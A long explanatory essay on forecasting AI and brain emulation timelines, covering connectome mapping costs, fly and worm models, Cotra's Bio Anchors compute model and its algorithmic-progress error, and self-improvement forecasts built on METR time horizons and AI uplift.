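Biologists published the worm's wiring map in 1986, but it did not quickly lead to an emulation. One of the most complete models, BAAIWorm from 2024, includes only 136 of the 300 neurons and reproduces one kind of zigzag crawling. The map leaves out a good deal of how the neurons communicate. When researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the map did not predict. Worm neurons also communicate by releasing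 chemicals outside their synapses, which the map does not show.

Worms are also hard to record because they twist as they crawl. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict their brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The team estimated from scaling that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

In their summary of the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". They estimate that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The largest mouse recordings cover a million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times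 as many. If capacity kept growing fivefold per decade, researchers would reach that rate in about 2080 and the equivalent for a human brain in about 2125.

Even those dates depend on the trend continuing, which physics may prevent. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells much more than a millimetre below the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers emulating large brains will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They propose learning the rules for this inference in small animals, where researchers can measure structure and activity together. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

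For brains with fewer than a million neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations could arrive "within the decade" and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons bases his estimate of three to eight years on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by trends. These forecasts are expert judgement from people with a stake in the field. Two of the report's five authors, Arkhipov and Philip Shiu, helped to build models that it reviews.

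The forecast is still useful because it can soon be checked, and work on zebrafish should give an early indication. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same larva's brain with an electron microscope. When they finish the wiring map, which Schons expected in 2026, modellers will be able to compare activity with wiring across nearly the whole brain of one animal.

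### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map every connection in a mouse's brain. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. People would then have to correct the mistakes software makes when it traces neurons from one image to the next. This proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, at least 96% of the combined cost, and the whole project could take 17 years.

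Proofreading costs so much because a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to check, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained on the shapes of thousands of checked neurons, which rejects joins between fragments that would produce an implausible shape. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. With that reduction, the proofreading cost in the Wellcome figures would fall to about $90–260 million, roughly as much as the imaging.

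Two other methods may help. Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels neurons with different combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell across a gap. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, this labelling made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

Schons thinks these advances make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in his essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are projections from much smaller samples. Collins, Huffman and Koene, in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, also think mouse connectomes could soon be feasible, but that human ones will take longer. Todd Huffman works for E11 Bio, so their opinion is not entirely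 independent.

Mapping a human connectome would require an industrial-scale effort. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

### What the fly models get right

The fly offers the best evidence so far on how much a wiring map can explain. Shiu's team modelled about 127,400 of its neurons with a single rule, by which each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is:

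strength = W × s(i) × n(i, j)

Here n(i, j) is the number of synapses between the two neurons on the map, and s(i) is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the team had to fit. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

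With only that number fitted, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, such as which neurons a fly needs to feed or groom. It also pointed to a new finding, that one type of taste neuron inhibits feeding. A separate team modelled about 45,000 neurons of the visual system, taking the wiring from partial maps and training the remaining settings so that the model could detect motion. The simulated cells came to respond most strongly to the same directions of motion as real ones, and the model depended heavily on correct wiring.

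These results support Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that wiring and local rules can be enough, but mostly for simple acts lasting a few seconds. Shiu's team tuned their model on the feeding circuit and tested it mainly on feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated. It leaves out direct electrical links between cells, treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation, and cannot learn. It also does not fly, court or sing, all of which a real fly does with the same brain.

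In 2026 people argued over whether anyone had "uploaded" a fly. A lifelike video cannot settle the question, because an ordinary artificial neural network, trained by imitation and trial and error, can already make a detailed virtual fly body walk and fly realistically without using the fly's wiring. Anyone who connects a copied brain to such a body has to show that the brain, rather than a controller trained for the purpose, is producing the behaviour.

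The answer also depends on the definition. Shiu's model includes about 91% of the fly brain's neurons, which meets the 2025 report's 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the 95% threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' later summary. An upload would also have to copy a particular fly, and flies have individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that lasts for days. Shiu's team tested their model against other flies, so the results cannot show whether it has the habits of the fly that supplied the map. By that standard, the models Zanichelli and colleagues review give no reason to think anyone has uploaded a fly.

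### Compared with the forecasts of 2005 and 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap that simulating every spiking neuron in a human brain in real time would take 10^18 operations per second, which supercomputers would reach by 2019 if the trend continued. Fugaku, which came into service around 2021, manages about 4 × 10^17, so raw computing power was close to schedule. Actual simulations are further behind. In 2023, the Digital Twin Brain ran at least 65 times slower than real time, mainly because its chips spent so long waiting for data from one another, even though it had only a twentieth of the connections that the roadmap assumed.

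The roadmap was less accurate about which problems would be hardest. It stressed computing power and money for scanning, and both obstacles have eased. Computers are now nearly adequate for simple models, and the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. But researchers still can't reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure, and the roadmap's dates were based on the assumption that they could.

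Kurzweil's claim that brain scanning and brain data were doubling every year has been less accurate. At that rate, the capacity to record neurons would have grown about 130,000-fold from 2008 to 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it grew about a hundredfold. Kurzweil also expected a complete map of a human brain by the 2020s, which is still a long way off.

### If advanced AI comes first

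Many AI forecasters expect machines to outperform human researchers well before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation. If these forecasters are right, AI will do much of the remaining work on brain emulation.

If AI did everything in the Wellcome plan except the imaging, including the proofreading, instantly and at no cost, the project's cost would fall by at least 96%. The project would be only about three times as fast, because the imaging would still take five years unless the project bought more microscopes.

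One recent expansion-microscopy method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 330 years to image a mouse brain and 890,000 years to image a human one. Another microscope collects image data 56 times as fast, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. Even if engineers could combine its speed with the resolution of the slower method, 16,000 microscopes would take a year to image a human brain. AI might well design something better, but factories would still have to build it and laboratories would have to prepare the tissue.

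Schons doubts that a large speed-up is possible because the chemistry is slow and each step depends on earlier ones. People also need years of practice to handle tissue well, and there are ethical limits on the use of human brains. Scientists might discover that an accurate model requires hundreds of molecular labels per neuron instead of a few. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that recorded the wrong molecules could not go back for the right ones. A team would want to test the whole method on mice before trying it on a person.

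These are good reasons to doubt that AI could reduce decades of work to weeks, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could reduce them to a few years. Much of the time in Schons's forecast goes to raising money, training people and finding out how structure determines function. Large numbers of AIs doing research would help with at least the last. Schons also describes AI that speeds up some parts of the work, whereas the forecasters who expect superintelligence predict AI that does research better than people.

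Early superintelligence could also weaken one motive for emulating brains. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped that copying human thought into AI would make it safer, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure of this. He now emphasises the benefits for science and medicine. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so when it is achieved also depends on whether funders consider those benefits sufficient reason to support it.

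## How are dates for superhuman AI worked out from computing power?

Forecasters who don't expect engineers to copy a brain can still use the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need. Moravec and Kurzweil worked out when people could afford a computer as powerful as a brain. More recent forecasters work out when a company could afford to train a neural network of that power. Training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network, for example, needs about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times more (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

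The fullest model of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That would probably take AI about as capable as people, so Cotra's dates are for an earlier milestone than superintelligence. Her model estimates when somebody could first afford to train such an AI, and she uses that year as a stand-in for its arrival.

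### The brain's computing power

Joseph Carlsmith, then Cotra's colleague, supplied the starting figure. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The first estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance. In the simplest version, about 10^15 synapses each handle about one spike a second, and each spike counts as one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation), which gives 10^15 FLOP per second. The second method scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit to set a maximum. The fourth, which Carlsmith only sketched, starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

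Carlsmith relied mainly on the first method and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. His central figure falls between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. It is an estimate of what would be enough with the right software, and a cleverly designed machine might need much less. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

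Cotra multiplied the central figure by ten, mainly because things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The AI in her model therefore uses 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

### From running an AI to training one

Cotra estimates the cost of training with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

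F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns, and K × P^α is the number of examples it needs to learn from. Experiments with existing networks suggested that α is about 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which implies roughly 10^13 examples.

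H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. If H is 30,000 subjective seconds, a little over eight hours, the formula gives 10^16 × 30,000 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's median for horizons of this kind is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just their midpoints.

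Ajeya Cotra calls the horizon length, the time over which a skill plays out, her biggest source of uncertainty. A useful AI would have to learn some skills that play out in seconds and others that take months, and nobody knew in what proportion. In one simple version, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with 20% it is 4.4 years. Training with the longer average horizon takes about 150,000 times as much computing power.

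Cotra treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses, or "anchors". She added three more based on human learning, the genome and evolution.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | An AI learns about as efficiently as a growing child, after a penalty | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
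| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback over 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback over 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computing than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

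For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, because networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Finally, she ruled out or discounted the amounts of computing that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built transformative AI if so little were enough, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

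The evolution anchor multiplies 10^21 animals by 10,000 FLOP per second each and by 10^16 seconds. It treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous. Cotra thought that AI developers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. She did not lower the estimate, partly because she might have missed other computation, such as simulating the DNA of very simple animals.

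The genome anchor needs fewer examples because the human genome contains only about 750 million bytes. But researchers would have to find a network design with hundreds of thousands of times fewer parameters than usual for its computing power. Cotra doubted they could do this soon, although she thought the genome might indicate how much of the training needs long horizons.

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the biology narrows the answer very little. Where the forecast falls in that range depends on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement.

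### Turning FLOP into a year

To get a date, Cotra needed to know how fast training would become affordable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her three assumptions about this. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the most expensive training run is $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, or every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor.

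Forecasters often combine the last term with the other two as "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The core of the model is then one line:

years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, illustrates the calculation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. At Cotra's rate it would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Training would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and, if the requirement halved every two years, about 5 × 10^33 with 2025 algorithms. That is 7.1 orders of magnitude more than $1 billion would buy in 2025. Each year spending grows by a factor of 1.41, compute per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.41,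 so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6, or 0.42 orders of magnitude. Closing the gap takes 7.1 ÷ 0.42 = 17 years, which gives 2042.

The full model gives later dates because its growth curves flatten as they approach limits, and because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require so much computation. If none of the anchors is enough, Cotra assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century. Her model gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 defensible. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

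### The growth rate that was too low

Alexander returned to the model in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's growth terms with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had forecast spending and hardware prices fairly well, although she did not account for companies also training for longer. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. They improved by about 200%, so each year's algorithms needed only a third as much computing as the previous year's. Computing itself grew 3.6 times a year, so effective compute grew 10.7 times a year.

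Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow task like image recognition, but could not yet measure progress towards transformative AI. This was sensible but turned out to be the wrong correction. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. Matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of later AI. Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

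Repeating the medium-horizon calculation with different rates shows how much this mattered.

| Assumption | Gap in 2025, in orders of magnitude | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms twice as efficient every two years (Cotra) | 7.1 | 2.6 times | 2042 |
| Twice as efficient every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 6.7 | 3.1 times | 2039 |
| Three times as efficient every year (Epoch AI) | 5.5 | 5.6 times | 2032 |
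| The same, with computing growing 3.6 times a year | 5.5 | 10.7 times | 2030 |

Cotra's caution therefore accounts for only about three of the ten years between the first date and the third, and using AlexNet as the measure accounts for the other seven. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up research.

These dates depend on a second correction, which Alexander doesn't discuss, that removes Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computing requirement at most a thousandfold by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, they would have reached that limit by the spring of 2026. If progress had then stopped, more and cheaper computing would have had to meet the rest of the requirement. With Cotra's figures for spending and prices,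 this would take until about 2043, no earlier than at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. The 2032 date in the table requires algorithms nearly 800,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, so it relies heavily on the measured trend continuing.

In February 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the growth terms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. This was a good criticism, because a range wide enough to include threefold yearly progress would have put more probability on early dates. The published model gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

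In his 2022 review, Alexander tested how sensitive the model was to its assumptions. He changed the weights, made algorithms improve faster and hardware more slowly, and cut the budget to a tenth. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which he found reassuring. But he made all the changes at once, so the faster algorithms and the smaller budget partly cancelled out. He also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every eighteen months, a 1.6-fold gain each year, which is far below the threefold gain that Epoch AI later measured.

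### Does the brain show what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach before anyone knew which numbers were wrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins as an imaginary argument with Moravec in 1988 about his forecast of human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky says that the date depends on three things, and that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. They are how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third.

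In his 2022 review, Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that space travel will begin when ships are as large as the Moon. Even if the trend in ship sizes were accurate, the forecast would be worthless, because a ship's size doesn't determine whether it can travel through space.

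Yudkowsky was also confident that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computing than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do much of its work in parallel. A computer chip can carry out billions of steps a second one after another, and some tasks take far fewer operations that way. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computing than physics requires. The first argument is good evidence that the brain's method uses more computing than necessary. The second is weaker, because wasting energy on each operation doesn't mean performing more operations than necessary. Neither argument shows when designers will learn to build a mind more efficiently.

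Cotra's model includes a term for algorithmic progress, which lowers the computing power required as people learn more. She and Yudkowsky agree that the requirement falls in this way, but disagree about whether it follows a trend that a forecaster can extrapolate.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific complaints about it but thought it useful for setting limits on the date. One reason to agree, given by Epoch AI, is that training one enormous network by existing methods is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. If that method would work, transformative AI should arrive by roughly the year it becomes affordable, or sooner if researchers find a cheaper one.

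This is the best argument for the model, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't defeat it, since a design that needs less computing would only bring the date forward. But if researchers are likely to find such a design, the median date must be earlier than the latest date. Cotra nevertheless used the year when the computing would become affordable as her central estimate, because she guessed that unexpected shortcuts and delays would roughly cancel out. AI could also arrive after the supposed latest date. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even as much computing as evolution used would be insufficient, and a shortage of training data or a change in the law could delay an AI that a company could otherwise afford.

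### A wrong parameter or a wrong structure

Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra built a good model but got one number badly wrong. Developers did improve AI mainly by using more computing power, and the measured relations between computing power and performance have mostly held. Alexander sees no sign so far of the new approach that Yudkowsky expected would make the calculation irrelevant. The nearest candidate is letting an AI system use more computing power while it works out an answer, a practice that spread from 2024, but he thinks its effect was too small to explain the error in Cotra's model.

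A critic replied in 2026 that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much computing power for training as the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of its improvement presumably came from reasoning at greater length, which a model based only on training leaves out. Another commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that its benefit is small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained through training. The critic is right that a forecast based only on training will miss progress made in other ways. But the threefold yearly gain in algorithms is enough by itself to make the medium-horizon date ten years earlier, so the fact that the forecast was too late is poor evidence that a new approach was responsible.

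The critic also argued that the nematode estimate, an absurd result at one extreme, should have been a warning about the method, and that averaging it with other estimates hid the problem. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. If so, the nematode estimate has little effect on the forecast, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong.

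His own check of the anchors uses "horizon" in a different sense from Cotra's. He says the anchor with the shortest horizon is ruled out because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through tasks that take hours. He is referring to the length of tasks the finished AI can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example. Her short-horizon anchor covers the possibility that an AI trained mostly on quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, could go on to do longer tasks. If language models manage day-long tasks after such training, that anchor becomes more plausible.

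The corrected model gives 2030, in line with what many forecasters now expect, but this agreement is weak evidence for the model. The forecasts can't yet be checked against the outcome, because nobody has trained an AI that has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. They also aren't independent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, recalls adjusting each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Someone objected that a method able to give either 2030 or 2050 must depend on the user's intuition. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that they still played a central role. The model makes clear which beliefs lead to a given date, but its users still have to supply those beliefs.

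On the evidence so far, Cotra was right that computing power would drive progress and would grow steadily enough to measure. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that she could put a number on the growth of knowledge, the second of his three unknowns, which he had called much harder to quantify than computing power. Her forecast failed because she got a parameter for that growth wrong. Yudkowsky also appears to have been right that 2050 was too late, though he offered few dates of his own.

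His third unknown, the computing needed at a given level of knowledge, remains untested. Some later modellers have estimated it without relying on the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps growth terms like Cotra's but uses scaling laws, the measured relations between a network's computing and its performance, to set an upper limit on the training requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that other forecasters kept Cotra's requirement and added the effect of AI on research.

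The anchors will become testable if the trends continue. With algorithms improving threefold a year and Cotra's figures for spending and prices, the largest training runs would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2028, the medium-horizon one in 2032 and the long-horizon one in 2037. They would pass the evolution anchor in about 2041, although algorithms would by then have to be ten billion times as efficient as in 2020. If training runs pass several of these levels and transformative AI still hasn't arrived, slow growth can't explain the delay, and the estimate of how much computing power transformative AI needs must be too low.

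## Can dates be derived from AI speeding up its own development?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that AI could drive its own progress. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could control it. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000, but that date doesn't follow from his argument, which covers only what happens once the machine exists. He also assumed that the gain from each improvement would outweigh the growing difficulty of the next.

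Present-day forecasters assume the feedback starts earlier. AI far less capable than Good's machine can still speed up AI research by writing the code for experiments, while people do most of the thinking. To get a date from this, a forecaster has to estimate how much AI helps now, how fast that help is growing and how quickly the research is getting harder.

### The condition for an explosion

Economists' models of scientific research offer a way to write the condition down. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power. Let L be the research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Then:

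growth rate of S = k × L^a × C^(1 − a) × S^(−b)

Here k is a constant, a is the weight of labour relative to computing power, and b reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, growth from the same research effort slows by a factor of 2^b.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Steady growth in L and C can then offset the rising difficulty and produce smooth exponential progress. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. With C fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a − b), and progress accelerates if a > b.

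Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets a at 0.55, a figure from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Suppose the first doubling of S takes six months. If b is 0.4, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes 2.4 months. If b is 0.7, each takes 11% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes more than 15 months. Estimates of b are rough, and a modest error in b can change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

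### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of AI's ability to do research-like work comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

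chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

The number s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, not that the model itself works for that long.

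Horizons have been growing faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), at which horizons grow tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

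These are real measurements, but they have become less precise as the tasks have got longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that the figures for how long humans take on the longest tasks are often guesses. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's earlier tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The longest horizon is thus about 50 times the shortest, a gap equal to 20 months of progress at the current rate. Models do worst where success is hard to define. Deciding what to test is a large part of research,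 but when METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Inferring automated research from a long horizon therefore requires a further assumption. In a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) considered a scenario in which AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects. Given that scenario, the specialists' median chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029 was only 20.5%, and the superforecasters' was 18%. The groups were tiny, but their answers show that informed people didn't take such a speedup for granted.

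### The curve in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the assumption explicit. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team thought nobody had plausibly worked through such a story from start to finish.

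One of the two methods behind the dates extended METR's horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The modellers gave weight both to steady doubling and to faster growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticized this method in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, whatever its starting length. The table shows this effect for an invented case in which the first doubling takes four months and the target is a horizon of one working month.

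| Horizon at the start | Time to target with steady doubling | Time to target if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 seconds | 61 months | 32 months |

Making the AI sixty times worse at the start delays the target by two years on the first curve but by only seven months on the second. On the second curve, the horizon is infinite after 40 months from either starting point. That forecast's date therefore comes mainly from the shape the forecaster chose, and depends little on what AI can do today. Titotal also found that the steeper curve, when extended back in time, didn't match METR's earlier measurements, and that the team had circulated a graph of a curve that the model didn't produce.

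Lifland agreed that some of these were mistakes, and the team corrected the model. They still defended a curve that steepens. An AI that can do everything people can do must be able to handle a task of any length, and steady doubling never reaches that point. Going from one-year to two-year projects also probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. This is a fair argument for some steepening at some stage, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% or starting the steepening now.

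The doubling time has shortened since then, as the steeper curve implies. But a one-time speed-up would look much the same over so short a period, and METR has also changed its tasks. Epoch AI compared seven curve shapes for AI progress, including one that fits a separate line, with its own slope, to models that reason at length. When the *AI 2027* model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected that the team had missed something.

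### From horizons to uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had lost confidence in horizons as a basis for dates. Nobody knew what horizon would correspond to automated programming, or whether any finite horizon would. The group now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version of its new model, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that AI that gives no help counts as zero:

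months until programming is automated = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, and D is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

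| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 13 months (September 2027) | 10 months (June 2027) |
| 2 times | 21 months (May 2028) | 15 months (November 2027) |
| 1.2 times | 33 months (May 2029) | 24 months (August 2028) |
| 1.04 times | 44 months (April 2030) | 32 months (April 2029) |

The endpoint matters much less. Raising U from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date.

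All the starting values in the table are based on some evidence. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR experiment that timed developers with and without AI. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Self-reports are probably too high. METR (2026) notes that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed the tools made them about 20% faster.

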